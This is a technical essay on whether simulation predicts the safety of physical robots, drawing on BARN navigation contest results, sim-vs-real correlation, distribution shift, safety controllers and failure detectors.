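### The simulated ranking was somewhat better

In the physical finals, each team has five timed trials per course. The best three count, for a result out of nine. The table lists these results, with the finalists ordered by simulated score. If the simulated ranking matched the physical one, the numbers in every row would decrease from left to right.

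| Contest | Best in simulation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 8 | 4 | | | |
| 2023 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 2024 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | | |
| 2025 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | | |
| 2026 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 3 | | |

The table contains 36 pairs of teams that met in the same final. Two pairs tied, and in 26 of the other 34, the team with the higher simulated score also did better on the physical robot. Guessing would get about 17 right. The finalist with the highest simulated score won three of the five finals, which would happen by luck about one time in ten. The simulated ranking therefore seems to help predict the physical one, although half of the 26 correct pairs come from 2023, and one unusual team affects several pairs.

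Temple University's policy ranked first in simulation in 2022 but last on hardware. The team had trained it with reinforcement learning in a simulated lobby with 34 pedestrians, using a smaller robot than the Jackal. Most of its physical collisions were light grazes along the side, which the team believed a robot of the size used in training might have avoided.

In 2023 the top three teams in simulation also finished as the top three in the physical competition, in the same order. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2023) saw this as a sign that the sim-to-real gap had narrowed, and suggested that this might be because fewer teams relied on learned policies. Later results don't fit that explanation well. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that a learned policy, trained to imitate the 2023 winner's software, came first both in simulation and on hardware. In 2026 none of the finalists used machine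 learning, yet 11 of the 12 cold trials failed.

The largest upset came in 2025, when RRSL, a team from Michigan Technological University, won with 7 out of 9 after placing seventh of the nine teams in simulation, with a score of 0.3558. The organisers had banned fine-tuning on the first course that year, and RRSL finished all five of its trials there, while the other three finalists finished none. In their report on the 2025 contest, Xiao, Xu and colleagues write that everybody then agreed to allow tuning again. RRSL's robustness could not be predicted from its simulated score. Because that score combines speed with safety, it is also impossible to tell from it whether the team lost points by driving slowly or by crashing.

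### Close scores and missing teams

The simulated test has become too easy to separate the best teams. In 2026 the second-placed team, EW-Glab from Ewha Womans University, scored 0.4880, and UFAM + INDT scored 0.4814. Even if all 500 runs per team were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.005, so the 0.0066 gap could easily be due to chance. On the physical courses, EW-Glab scored 5 and UFAM + INDT scored 0.

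After high scores clustered together, the organisers raised the maximum from 0.25 to 0.5 in 2024, and they are considering another increase. A higher maximum separates teams by speed but does little to separate them by safety, because a collision scores zero under either maximum. The number of successful runs has decided the winner of every physical final. Denser simulated courses would probably make the qualifier a better predictor.

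The finals also can't show how well the simulator separates good software from bad, because weak teams aren't invited. The 12th-placed team in 2026 scored 0.0517 and would presumably have done badly on hardware too. Leaving out such teams makes the simulator look less useful than it is.

Other absences make simulation look more useful. KKato, an independent participant who came third in simulation in 2026, travelled to the finals but withdrew after failing to get the software working on the physical Jackal. The table of physical results leaves out this almost complete failure of transfer. The 2025 simulation leader didn't attend that year's finals.

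### What a result out of nine leaves out

Counting only the best three of five trials makes a robot look more reliable than it is. A robot that succeeds in half of its trials scores 76% on average under this rule. The 2023 winner, a team from KU Leuven and the research centre Flanders Make, scored 9 out of 9 although it failed three of its 15 timed trials. The rule is reasonable for a contest because it lets teams take risks for speed, but a safety rate has to include every trial.

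The 2026 report lists every run, so it is possible to recount them. The last column includes the cold trials.

| Team | Simulated score | Least possible success in simulation | Counted physical result | Successes in all listed physical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 0.4975 | 99.5% | 7 of 9 | 7 of 18 |
| EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 97.6% | 5 of 9 | 7 of 18 |
| UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 96.3% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 18 |
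| Team Robo | 0.4515 | 90.3% | 3 of 9 | 3 of 18 |

By this count, the winner and the runner-up succeeded equally often. EW-Glab got through the second course in five of six runs, but only three of those five count toward the official total. EW-Glab was also much faster.

EW-Glab might have done better still without radio interference. A robot-racing contest next door disrupted the wireless link that teams used to adjust their software and set the robot's goal. EW-Glab's session on the third course coincided with a semi-final of that contest, and the team couldn't connect to its robot for most of the session. IN2BOT had no interruptions on the same course. The results list all six of EW-Glab's runs there as failures, but some may have had nothing to do with navigation.

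The physical results also depend heavily on how well each team adjusts its software on site. The 2022 winner, from the University of Texas at Austin, spent the first 20 minutes of each 30-minute session looking for settings that would get the robot through. It then completed three cautious runs before trying to go faster, which usually ended in a collision.

Some teams changed their software as well as its settings between simulation and the physical rounds. Inventec, the 2023 runner-up, checked for obstacles ahead with one method in simulation and another on the robot. The 2024 winner added a safety check only for the physical rounds. The simulator never ran this software, so its results can hardly predict how the software performs. The contest is therefore better evidence about a team's whole process, from simulation to a working robot, than about the accuracy of the simulator.

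The definition of a collision also changed. In 2025 a physical trial failed only if the robot moved a box, so a light graze no longer counted. In the simulated round, any collision still meant a score of zero. Many of Temple's grazes in 2022 might not have counted as failures under the 2025 rule, which could have changed the 2022 ranking.

The rule probably made less difference to RRSL's win. Its robot touched boxes in two of its five runs on the first course, but the other three were clean, and only three runs could count. The report doesn't give the number of grazes in RRSL's four successes on the later courses. If all four included one, a stricter rule would have cut its total from seven successes to three, the same as the runner-up, RobotiXX, which touched nothing in its three successful runs.

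### Did the robots fail in the same way?

BARN offers little evidence on whether a simulator predicts the kinds of failure that physical robots have, because the simulated score doesn't distinguish a collision from a robot that gets stuck. Both were common on the physical courses. In 2022 collisions caused most failures, but many robots got stuck in a loop of detecting an obstacle, turning on the spot, backing up, driving forward and detecting the same obstacle again.

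These two failures have very different consequences for safety. The 2022 organisers also tried the Dynamic Window Approach, a widely used planner, on the physical courses. It was safer than the teams' own software but often got stuck in narrow gaps. In simulation, its two versions had finished 10th and 11th out of 11. A buyer who used the simulated ranking to choose the robot least likely to hit something would have rejected this planner.

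Some physical failures had no counterpart in the qualifier. The goal had fixed coordinates on a known map in simulation but not on the physical course, so the University of Almería's 2023 team found that its robot's task was close to exploration. In 2025 one physical course had several possible routes. On one route, a robot saw a dead end and recorded it on its map. On another, it missed the dead end, later turned back towards what looked like open space, and got stuck. The organisers decided to build future courses with only one route, which makes the contest fairer but removes a problem that robots will meet in ordinary buildings.

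Two systems with identical success rates could have almost no kinds of failure in common. To find out whether failures match between simulation and physical tests, testers would need to label each failure in both, for example as a graze, a head-on collision, a loop or a lost connection, and then compare the proportions.

### Measuring agreement with a correlation

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed a single number for how well a simulator predicts differences between policies. They called it the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. It is the ordinary correlation between each policy's simulated result $s$ and its physical result $r$:

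$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\text{Cov}(s,r)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_r}$$

A correlation of 1 means the physical results rise along a straight line as the simulated ones rise, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. In the example at the start of this section, simulator A has a correlation of 1 and simulator B has −1. A constant error in the rates doesn't change the correlation, so it can't show whether a robot is safe enough to use.

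The researchers scanned a laboratory, built a copy of it in the simulator Habitat, and ran nine navigation policies in both. With the settings from a 2019 contest, the correlation between success in simulation and success in the laboratory was only 0.18, mainly because of how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall. The policies learned to use this as a shortcut, sliding along walls and around corners. A physical robot that tries this stops or gets damaged.

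After the researchers retuned the simulator, which included switching off the sliding, the correlation rose to 0.844. With nine policies, the 95% interval is about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation before retuning and 0.41 to 0.97 for the one after, so the correlations alone are weak evidence of how much the simulator improved. The explanation is more convincing, because the sliding is directly visible in the simulator. Counting contacts in simulation would also have exposed the problem without a physical robot, since the policies with the best shortcuts would have had the most collisions.

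### Why violation rates are harder to compare than success rates

A low correlation doesn't always mean that the simulator is wrong. Physical rates come from a few runs each, and the resulting noise pulls the correlation towards zero. If the simulated rates are exact, the expected correlation is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between policies}}{\text{variance between policies} + \text{sampling variance}}}$$

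Suppose a perfect simulator predicts the results of many policies, each tested in 30 physical runs. Across policies, success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, while violation rates average 20% with a standard deviation of only 5 points.

| | Typical difference between policies | Sampling error with 30 runs | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 25 points | 9.1 points | 0.94 |
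| Violations | 5 points | 7.3 points | 0.57 |

The simulator in this example predicts both success and safety perfectly, but a reader who saw these two correlations might conclude that it predicts success well and safety poorly. Testers can get a clearer answer by choosing policies with very different violation rates or by running each policy more times. With 120 runs per policy, the expected correlation for violations would rise to 0.81.

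The number of policies also affects how precisely the correlation can be estimated. If the correlation across 12 policies is zero, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.57 to 0.57. Narrowing that to about ±0.3 would take 43 policies, far more than most laboratories can test on hardware. Testing each policy on several tasks can provide more pairs of simulated and real results, but the pairs are not fully independent, because a clumsy policy tends to be clumsy at every task.

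### When the physical robot does better

A simulator can also exaggerate the danger. *GASE* (2026) presents a system that builds simulated rooms from panoramic video. To test it, the researchers trained a navigation policy further in a simulated copy of a real room, then ran the policy in both the copy and the real room.

| Task | Physical robot before the training | Simulator after the training | Physical robot after the training |
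|---|---|---|---|
| Find the microwave | 75% | 83% | 100% |
| Find a red fire-extinguisher box | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Go straight to the wall, then turn left | 100% | 50% | 100% |

*GASE* attributes the lower simulated figures to stricter treatment of collisions in the simulator. That is plausible, but these success rates can't confirm it. The physical robot may have touched fewer things, or touched just as many and kept going. Counting contacts in both settings would show which happened.

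The paper concludes that the gap is minimal. That is reasonable for its robot arm, which had success rates of 67%, 60% and 67% in simulation and 73%, 60% and 67% on hardware. For navigation, the simulator was wrong by 17 to 50 percentage points, although in the less dangerous direction. The third task also appeared hardest in simulation, but the physical robot completed it every time, even before the extra training, so someone relying on the simulator would have worked on the wrong task.

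The number of trials was probably small, since all the navigation percentages are consistent with 12 runs per task. A robot that succeeds in all 12 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 22%. A strict simulator also does not guarantee a safe robot, because it may count harmless brushes against furniture as failures and still miss a glass door.

### Changing one thing at a time

Many things change at once when a robot moves from a simulator to a real room, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference in its violation rate. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem within the simulator by making four altered versions of each of ManiGuard's 200 robot-arm tasks.

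- Appearance: the object that the robot has to handle gets an unusual, strongly saturated colour, but keeps its shape and weight.
- Wording: the instruction uses different verbs and prepositions with the same meaning.
- Position: the objects move to another part of the table within the robot's reach.
- Surroundings: the table stands in a different room.

Only the room changes. The goal, the robot, the cameras and the safety rule stay the same, so if a policy breaks more rules, the room is the likely reason. Including the original versions, there are 1,000 scenarios. Each policy ran every scenario three times from a saved starting state, for 3,000 runs per policy.

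Peng and colleagues found that failures generally got worse under these changes and that different policies were sensitive to different ones. The safest policy in the standard scenes may therefore rank lower when someone moves the table, and a test in a single laboratory would include only one combination of these conditions. The four changes affect what the robot sees and reads and where things are, but not friction, weight or motor delay, so a policy could pass all of them and still drop a glass because its real gripper slips.

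The team also ran the benchmark on a physical Franka arm. The main patterns from simulation appeared there too, including tasks the robot completed while breaking a safety rule. The researchers describe the agreement as partial and regard simulation as a useful but imperfect indicator of real safety problems.

Even close agreement between the simulated and physical results would be limited evidence, because the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones and a person scored the physical runs. A person can't apply the limits on tipping and spilling as precisely as the program that scores the simulated runs.

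Results from simulation and hardware could therefore differ because of the scoring instead of the physics. To separate these causes, the operator could also score videos of the simulated runs. If the operator and the program disagree on 10% of those runs, for example, scoring alone could explain a 10-point difference between simulation and hardware.

### Does a safety controller's benefit carry over?

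Three of the 2026 studies described earlier measured how many accidents a safety controller prevents, both in simulation and on hardware. In this table, the hardware figures for the robot hand are the number of drops divided by the 1,200 goals in each condition.

| Study and event | Simulation, without → with controller | Hardware, without → with controller |
|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues: episodes with a collision | 47% → 14% | 57% → 21% |
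| Corsi and colleagues: indoor episodes with a violation (simulation) or collision (hardware) | 1.3–2.7% → 0% | 27.8% → 0% |
| Chuang and colleagues: drops per goal, motion capture on hardware | 9.1% → 4.5% | 1.3% → 0.3% |
| Chuang and colleagues: drops per goal, wrist camera on hardware | 9.1% → 4.5% | 7.3% → 3.8% |

In every row, the controller helped both in simulation and on the physical robot. For Yoo and colleagues' wheeled robot, the benefit was similar in both settings: the controller prevented collisions in 33% of simulated episodes and 36% of physical ones. With 90 physical episodes per condition, the physical figure could be off by about 13 points either way.

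The rates carried over much less well. Without its shield, Corsi and colleagues' robot had at least ten times as many bad episodes on hardware as in simulation, partly because the physical arena was small. With motion capture, Chuang and colleagues' robot hand dropped objects far less often than expected from simulation. That comparison is loose, since the simulated figures are only for a rubber duck and the physical ones include three other objects.

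A before-and-after comparison should be more reliable than a rate. If the simulated floor is too slippery or the room too crowded, the error affects the robot both with and without the controller, so some of it cancels out. This doesn't happen when the simulator is wrong about the controller itself. The wineglass in Chuang and colleagues' camera tests is a likely example, because poor tracking on hardware seems to have made the controller much less effective than with the other objects.

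## What changes in the four measurements reveal about distribution shift

A robot may collide more often in a real building than in simulation because difficult situations are more common there, or because the robot handles the same situations worse. Both are forms of distribution shift. To address the first, engineers need a more realistic mix of test situations, while for the second they have to find out what the simulator got wrong.

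### A different mix, or different behaviour?

Suppose 90% of the passages in a simulator are open and 10% are narrow. The robot collides in 1% of the open ones and 10% of the narrow ones, so its overall collision rate is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1.9\%$$

In a real building, half the passages are narrow. If the robot drives as well there as in the simulator, it should collide in 5.5% of passages. If it actually collides in 12%, the mix explains 3.6 points of the 10.1-point increase, and the other 6.5 points come from something else. In general,

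$$r_{\text{real}} - r_{\text{sim}} = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,c_k + \sum_k q_k\,(d_k - c_k)$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of situation $k$ in the simulator and the building, and $c_k$ and $d_k$ are the robot's collision rates in that situation. The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of changed behaviour within each situation.

The overall rate doesn't show where the behaviour changed. All of these results give 12%:

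| Collisions in open passages | Collisions in narrow passages | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | A general problem, such as slow brakes |
| 1% | 23% | A problem in tight spaces, such as an error in the robot's position |
| 14% | 10% | A problem in open spaces, such as glass walls or people |

Testers therefore can't identify a cause from one aggregate rate. They have to record what kind of passage each collision happened in and how many passages of each kind the robot went through.

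The calculation can miss a difference in the mix if its categories are too broad. Suppose the simulated robot collides in 5% of narrow passages without a door and 30% of those with one, and a fifth of the simulated narrow passages have doors. The overall rate for simulated narrow passages is still 10%. If 72% of the building's narrow passages have doors, the expected rate there is 23%, and the expected overall rate is exactly 12%. The unexplained 6.5 points would then come entirely from the building's larger share of narrow passages with doors.

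Both settings also have to use the same definition of a collision. Every real situation needs a simulated counterpart, because a simulator without glass walls, for example, gives no collision rate for them. The comparison also needs enough data. With 12 collisions in 100 passages, the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 20%, which just excludes 5.5%. With 6 in 50, the interval is about 5% to 24%, which includes 5.5%, so the mix alone could explain the result.

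### Running the same episodes in both settings

Testers can remove the effect of the mix of episodes by running identical episodes in the simulator and on the robot. Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, did this using a small wheeled robot in a furnished French castle and a modern office. They scanned both buildings and gave the robot the simulator's map, so the starting points and goals matched. They measured whether the robot reached its goal, not how often it collided.

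A policy trained in the simulated castle succeeded in all 11 simulated episodes but only 8 of the 11 physical ones. To find out whether a noisy simulator could stand in for physical tests, the researchers added different kinds of noise to it. Most noise in the camera images made little difference. Noise in the robot's movements reduced performance about as much as moving to the real castle did, or more. The physical robot also had to cope with thick carpets.

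Movement errors are therefore a likely cause, but the test doesn't rule out sensing errors. The simulated camera noise was random, while the real buildings had glass and mirrors, which can make a sensor consistently wrong about a whole surface.

The same study also shows how an average can hide a large reality gap. A policy trained only on other buildings succeeded in 8 of 11 simulated episodes in the castle and all 11 physical ones. In the office, it succeeded in all 10 simulated episodes but only 5 of the 10 physical ones. Pooling the two buildings gives 18 successes out of 21 in simulation and 16 out of 21 on hardware, which looks like close agreement.

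### Which measurement should change first

Aljalbout and colleagues list symptoms of each part of the reality gap, such as jerky or delayed movement when the simulated motors are too simple, but don't link them to safety measurements. The predictions in this table are inferences, except where the last column gives evidence.

| Cause | First measurement to change | Why | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
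| Contact physics, when handling objects | Collisions: more drops or worse damage | Friction between gripper and object matters only after they touch | Reasoning only |
| Contact physics, on the floor | Near misses for wheeled robots, recovery time for legged ones | Wheels need more distance to stop, and feet slip while the robot regains its balance | Reasoning only |
| Motors and delay | Near misses: clearances shrink | The robot stops later in every encounter, but hits something only in the closest ones | Calculation only, as in the braking example |
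| Sensing, in the policy alone | Interventions rise | The policy drives at obstacles that the safety controller still detects | Reasoning only |
| Sensing, shared with the safety controller | Near misses rise while interventions fall or come late | Neither program detects the danger in time | Partial: the robot hand's camera-based controller made smaller corrections to its handling of the wineglass, yet dropped it far more often |
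| Localisation (the robot's estimate of its own position) | Recovery time: the robot takes longer to return to its route | It plans from the wrong place, but can still avoid obstacles using a separate distance sensor | One incident in the tests by Corsi and colleagues |
| People's reactions | Near misses, in either direction | People speed up, slow down or step aside well before contact | Reasoning only |

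A longer delay and a slippery floor both reduce a wheeled robot's clearance. Repeating the same stop at two speeds can help to tell them apart, because their effects grow differently with speed. An extra delay of 0.2 seconds adds 10 centimetres to the stopping distance at 0.5 metres per second and 20 centimetres at 1.0. If the floor instead cuts the deceleration from 2 to 1 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows by about 6 centimetres at the lower speed and 25 at the higher one.

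Where problems occur can also help identify their cause. Localisation errors often cluster where the map is out of date or the walls look alike, while a motor delay should affect stops everywhere. Using the padded dummy suggested for near-miss tests would separate the effects of people's reactions from other causes.

### Fewer interventions, more near misses

It is particularly worrying when interventions fall while near misses rise. Both should fall if the robot is meeting less danger, and interventions should rise if it is meeting more danger and the safety controller is detecting it. The combination suggests a sensing fault that affects both the policy and the controller.

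Sharing a sensor between the policy and the safety controller can remove most of the benefit of having both. Suppose the policy would drive into an obstacle in 2% of encounters, and the controller fails to stop it in 2% of those cases. If their mistakes are independent, the robot collides in 0.04% of encounters. But if half of the policy's mistakes come from a sensor fault that also blinds the controller, the robot collides in at least 1% of encounters.

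As with any low intervention rate, testers need an outside tracker to see this pattern. Before blaming the sensor, they should check that nobody has loosened the controller's settings. They can do this by recalculating the interventions from the tracker's distances. If the rule would have triggered an intervention at the true distance, the sensing is probably at fault; otherwise, the rule is too permissive.

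Unfamiliar images can also make the predictions of learned safety programs unreliable. *SEVI* (2026) tests this for a safety critic, a network that predicts danger, by changing the camera's viewpoint and the arrangement of objects. In a USB task on a physical robot, the researchers introduced distracting objects and different cables. They measured how far the critic's internal features moved from their usual values, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features normally vary together. The distance was above 8.5, compared with an average of about 1.2 in familiar conditions. This large distance shows that the input was unfamiliar to the critic, but not that its predictions were wrong.

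### Confirming a cause

Aljalbout and colleagues divide most of the reality gap into a dynamics gap and a perception gap. The dynamics gap is

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a state the physical robot was in, $a$ is the command it received, and $T$ gives the probabilities of what happens next. $D$ measures how much the simulator's probabilities differ from the real ones. The perception gap is the same measure applied to what the sensors register in a given state.

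Each gap suggests a way to use recordings from the physical robot:

- **Replay the commands.** The tester starts the simulator in a recorded state, applies the recorded commands and compares the movements. The policy and its sensors play no part, so a mismatch points to motors, delay or contact. The simulator should restart from a recorded state every second or so, because small errors build up.
- **Replay the observations.** The tester feeds the policy real camera images and simulated images of the same scene. If the policy gives different commands, the difference comes from sensing. This is how Chuang and colleagues found the tracking errors for the wineglass.

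Replays can locate an error, but they don't show how many collisions it causes. To estimate that, testers can add the measured delay or sensor noise to the simulator and rerun the whole test. If the simulated collision rate rises to match the physical robot's, the error is large enough to explain the gap, although another error could have the same effect.

The opposite test removes the error from the physical robot, for example by supplying the policy with positions from a motion-capture system instead of from the robot's camera. If collisions then fall to the simulated rate, sensing was probably responsible. The case for a cause is much stronger when both tests support it than when only one does.

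ManiGuard changes one factor at a time, which makes the results easy to interpret but can miss the effects of combined changes. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 metre per second when it receives a command to stop 70 centimetres from a box.

| | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of 0.1 s | Stops 35 cm away | Stops 10 cm away |
| Delay of 0.3 s | Stops 15 cm away | Hits the box |

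Neither the longer delay nor the weaker brakes causes a collision on its own. A tester who tried each separately and counted only collisions would wrongly rule out both. When there are only a few suspected causes, every combination is worth testing in the simulator.

Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, show what can be learned when several factors change at once. They searched in simulation for group behaviours for eight small wheeled robots. The original simulator modelled collisions without friction, and the search found robots following walls and circling in a loose group. None of these behaviours worked on the physical robots, which couldn't slide along walls or past each other.

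The researchers then added friction to the simulator, lowered the speed limit to one at which the sensors worked reliably, and modelled the bumpers they had fitted to the robots. The search no longer found either behaviour. At the first attempt, 4 of 18 control programs from the original simulator worked on the physical robots, compared with 20 of 30 from the corrected one. Watching the robots gives good evidence that friction prevented wall following. But these results don't show that friction alone raised the success rate, because the speeds and bumpers changed too.

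### Correcting simulated collisions with ten real ones

Once testers have traced an error to contact physics, they still have to correct it. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, did this with very little physical data. A robot arm held a 3D-printed block and used it to strike other small blocks, while 16 motion-capture cameras recorded the results. Their method has three steps:

1. Simulate 100,000 impacts with different speeds, angles and contact settings, such as friction. Train a small neural network to predict how the struck block moves afterwards.
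2. Adjust the contact settings until the network's predictions fit ten real impacts. Then train the network itself on those impacts for ten small steps, to capture effects that the settings can't reproduce.
3. Use the network in the simulator whenever the two objects collide, and the ordinary physics engine for everything else.

The researchers tested the predictions on other real impacts. For a half-cylinder, 76% of predictions had an error below 10%, compared with 64% for the MuJoCo physics engine with its settings tuned to real data. The gains for square and triangular blocks were only about 5 percentage points. A network trained on the ten real impacts alone did worse than MuJoCo for every shape, so the improvement depended on the simulated impacts.

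They also trained a policy in each simulator to push the half-cylinder along a route with repeated strikes, without letting it leave a marked area. The physical results were:

| Route | Trained in MuJoCo | Trained in the corrected simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 (hardest) | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The overall improvement, from 7 to 18 successes out of 30, is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 30 runs tested the same trained policy on every route, so they are weaker evidence of how much another policy would improve.

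The recordings also helped to locate a remaining error. MuJoCo reproduced how quickly the square block stopped sliding but not how quickly it stopped spinning. When He and colleagues planned single strikes with the corrected simulator, the square and triangular blocks still ended up far from the intended orientation. The researchers suggest that the simulated friction against twisting is inaccurate, a much more specific explanation than a low success rate could provide.

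All of these collisions were deliberate, so the study didn't measure how often a robot hits things by accident. A correction of this kind could improve a simulator's estimate of how far a knocked glass slides and whether it falls off the table, but it wouldn't show how often the robot knocks the glass. Each pair of shapes also needs its own network, so covering a cluttered kitchen would take a lot of work.

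### When the safety controller causes the shift

A safety controller can create a distribution shift even in a perfect simulator. Many policies learn from human demonstrations recorded without a safety controller. When a controller pushes the robot off its intended path, the robot may end up in a position that none of the demonstrations covered.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, compared two controllers on a physical arm that sorted blocks beside a person. One used a control barrier function to steer the arm away from the person's hand. The other only slowed or stopped the arm along its planned path. The arm completed the task in 43% of 30 trials with the barrier function and 80% of 30 trials with the other controller. The barrier function often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy usually took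 a few seconds to recover when it recovered at all.

Braking avoided this problem partly because the policy received only camera images and joint angles, with no direct measurement of speed, so its inputs were much the same whether the arm moved slowly or quickly. But braking only works if the hazard moves away. If a box is blocking the path, the robot has to go around it.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, with an obstacle in the arm's direct path. They changed the kind of demonstrations but kept their number and the safety controller the same. The table gives the share of 20 physical trials in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

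| Demonstrations and controller | π0.5, sponge into basket | π0.5, close drawer | GR00T, sponge into basket | GR00T, close drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no controller | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths, with controller | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths without obstacles, with controller | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles, with controller | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

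The controller prevented every collision, whichever demonstrations the policy had learned from. When π0.5 had learned from direct demonstrations, adding the controller cut its overall success rate at closing the drawer, counting both safe and unsafe successes, from 45% to 5%. Training on varied demonstrations restored the lost success, which is strong evidence that unfamiliar positions caused much of the drop. In another test with equal amounts of data, safe success rose as the demonstrations included more ways around the obstacle.

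Huang and colleagues explain this with a measure of how much two sets of states differ, called total variation distance. Let $p_0$ be the states in the direct demonstrations, $p_\nu$ those in the new ones, and $p_S$ those the robot visits with the controller running. If a share $\beta$ of the demonstrations is new, the combined set $p'$ satisfies

$$\text{TV}(p',p_S) \le (1-\beta)\,\text{TV}(p_0,p_S) + \beta\,\text{TV}(p_\nu,p_S)$$

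New demonstrations bring the training data closer to the situations the robot will meet if they are closer to those situations than the direct demonstrations are. The experiment's results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't measure how close either set of demonstrations was.

Varied demonstrations didn't replace the controller. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of sponge-task trials after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

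This kind of shift can also raise the intervention count without any new hazards. Suppose each encounter with an obstacle triggers one intervention, and each intervention leaves the robot in a position that triggers another with probability $q$. The average is $1/(1-q)$ interventions per encounter. If $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the average doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, although the robot meets the same number of obstacles. Testers can check for this in simulation by placing the robot where an intervention left it and removing the obstacle. If the policy still can't continue, the unfamiliar position is the problem.

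### Do detectors of unfamiliar inputs warn in time?

Some programs monitor a robot for signs that it has entered unfamiliar conditions or is about to fail. To be useful for safety, such a detector must sound an alarm before most collisions, early enough for the robot to stop, and raise few false alarms. Published tests mostly measure whether detectors identify task failures or altered conditions, which is easier than warning of a collision.

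In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a failure detector that can also suggest a cause. It breaks a VLA's internal activity into features and names them after events such as "gripper near bowl" or "gripper closing next". If "gripper closing next" is active without "gripper near bowl", the policy is about to close the gripper too early, whereas an observer would see only that the gripper missed the bowl.

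In tests with three VLAs, the named features detected failures about as well as the full internal activity did, and for π0.5 they raised half as many false alarms. A failure here means never reaching the last stage of the task, so a robot that knocked over a glass on the way would count as successful.

Suppose 1% of episodes end in a collision, and a detector catches 80% of those but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. Only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting false alarms to 0.5% of the other episodes would raise the share of correct alarms to about 62%. *RAPT* (2026), a detector for humanoids trained in simulation, uses this 0.5% limit in its simulated tests, where its detection rate was 34 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. Several other detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar conditions reasonably well overall but missed many cases under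 this limit.

A common overall score, AUROC, can hide this weakness. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one, so it doesn't depend on any particular threshold. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) found that a simple method often scored above 90% AUROC but did much worse, and less consistently, with a fixed threshold.

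Thresholds can also fail to transfer. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) tested a detector of changed physics by moving robots from one simulator to another. The detector flagged 96–100% of altered episodes. The researchers had set its threshold to give false alarms in 1% of short time windows in the first simulator. In the second, the false-alarm rate stayed at 1% on flat ground but rose to as much as 7% on rough ground. Even 1% per window can be too much, because 63% of normal episodes with 100 independent windows will have at least one false alarm.

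Combining two signals can reduce false alarms. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sounds an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are unusually uncertain. It predicted 91% of failures. Requiring only one of the two signals caught more failures and gave earlier warnings, but with many more false alarms. The researchers suggest that this version may be preferable where a failure could hurt somebody. Another detector, Sentinel, watches for erratic actions and lack of progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and isn't designed to predict them.

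A detector of unfamiliar inputs cannot be relied on to catch a shared sensing fault. A glass wall may appear in the robot's depth images as a familiar empty corridor, while a harmless new poster might trigger an alarm. Testers should therefore include both kinds of case and report how long before contact each alarm came.

Other monitors look for gradual changes across many inputs, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). A simple version could catch the change of mix in the building example by sounding an alarm if at least 6 of the first 20 passages are narrow. The alarm would sound about 1% of the time with the simulator's mix and 98% of the time in the real building, where the robot would have had only two or three collisions on average by then. The same monitor would miss slow brakes, because they don't change how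 many passages are narrow.
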